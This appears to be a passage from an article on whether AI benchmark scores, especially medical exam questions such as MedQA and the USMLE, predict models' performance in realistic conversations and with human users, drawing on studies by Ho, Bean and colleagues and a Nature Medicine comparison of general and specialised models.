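A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

With one number per model, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The same number explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% among those with enough data. So one exam score is some guide to a model's other abilities, but a combination of many tests is better.

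Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, developers improved nearly everything at once, and any two abilities that improve every year will be correlated. A hospital choosing a model in 2026 has to compare models of about the same age, which can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one with images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They did not measure patients' health or clients' satisfaction.

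Scores near 100% make current models even harder to compare. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that gain would raise a score of 50% to 63%, but a score of 99% to only 99.4%. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the second increase is about five more right answers, a difference that chance or a few errors in the answer key could easily produce. Leading models already score above 99% on MedQA, so it can hardly measure another year of progress.

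The older medical cases show that such a ceiling can hide a large difference between models. GPT-4 scored 92% and o1-preview 97% on the diagnostic cases, but their scores for deciding what to do were 44 points apart.

EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that a recent *Nature Medicine* study compared three general-purpose models with two specialised products for doctors.

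| Tool | USMLE questions | Realistic healthcare conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT | above 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude | above 89.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 61.3% |

The exam questions correctly put the general-purpose models ahead of the specialised products, but they did not identify the best model for conversations. They also made the differences look small. The gap between the top and bottom tools was 9 points on the exam questions and nearly 27 in the conversations. (OpenEvidence's 89.6% is also well below the 100% that its maker had announced for the USMLE in 2025, presumably on different questions.)

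Bean and colleagues tested most directly whether exam questions predict results with human users. For each of their ten scenarios, they selected the MedQA questions about the same conditions, 236 in all, and gave them to the three models. Scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

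That result covers three models of the same generation, so it doesn't conflict with Ho's finding that scores rise together across many years of models. It also can't show whether people would do better with a much stronger model. AMIE's results in Boston suggest that they might, at least if the model asks the questions.
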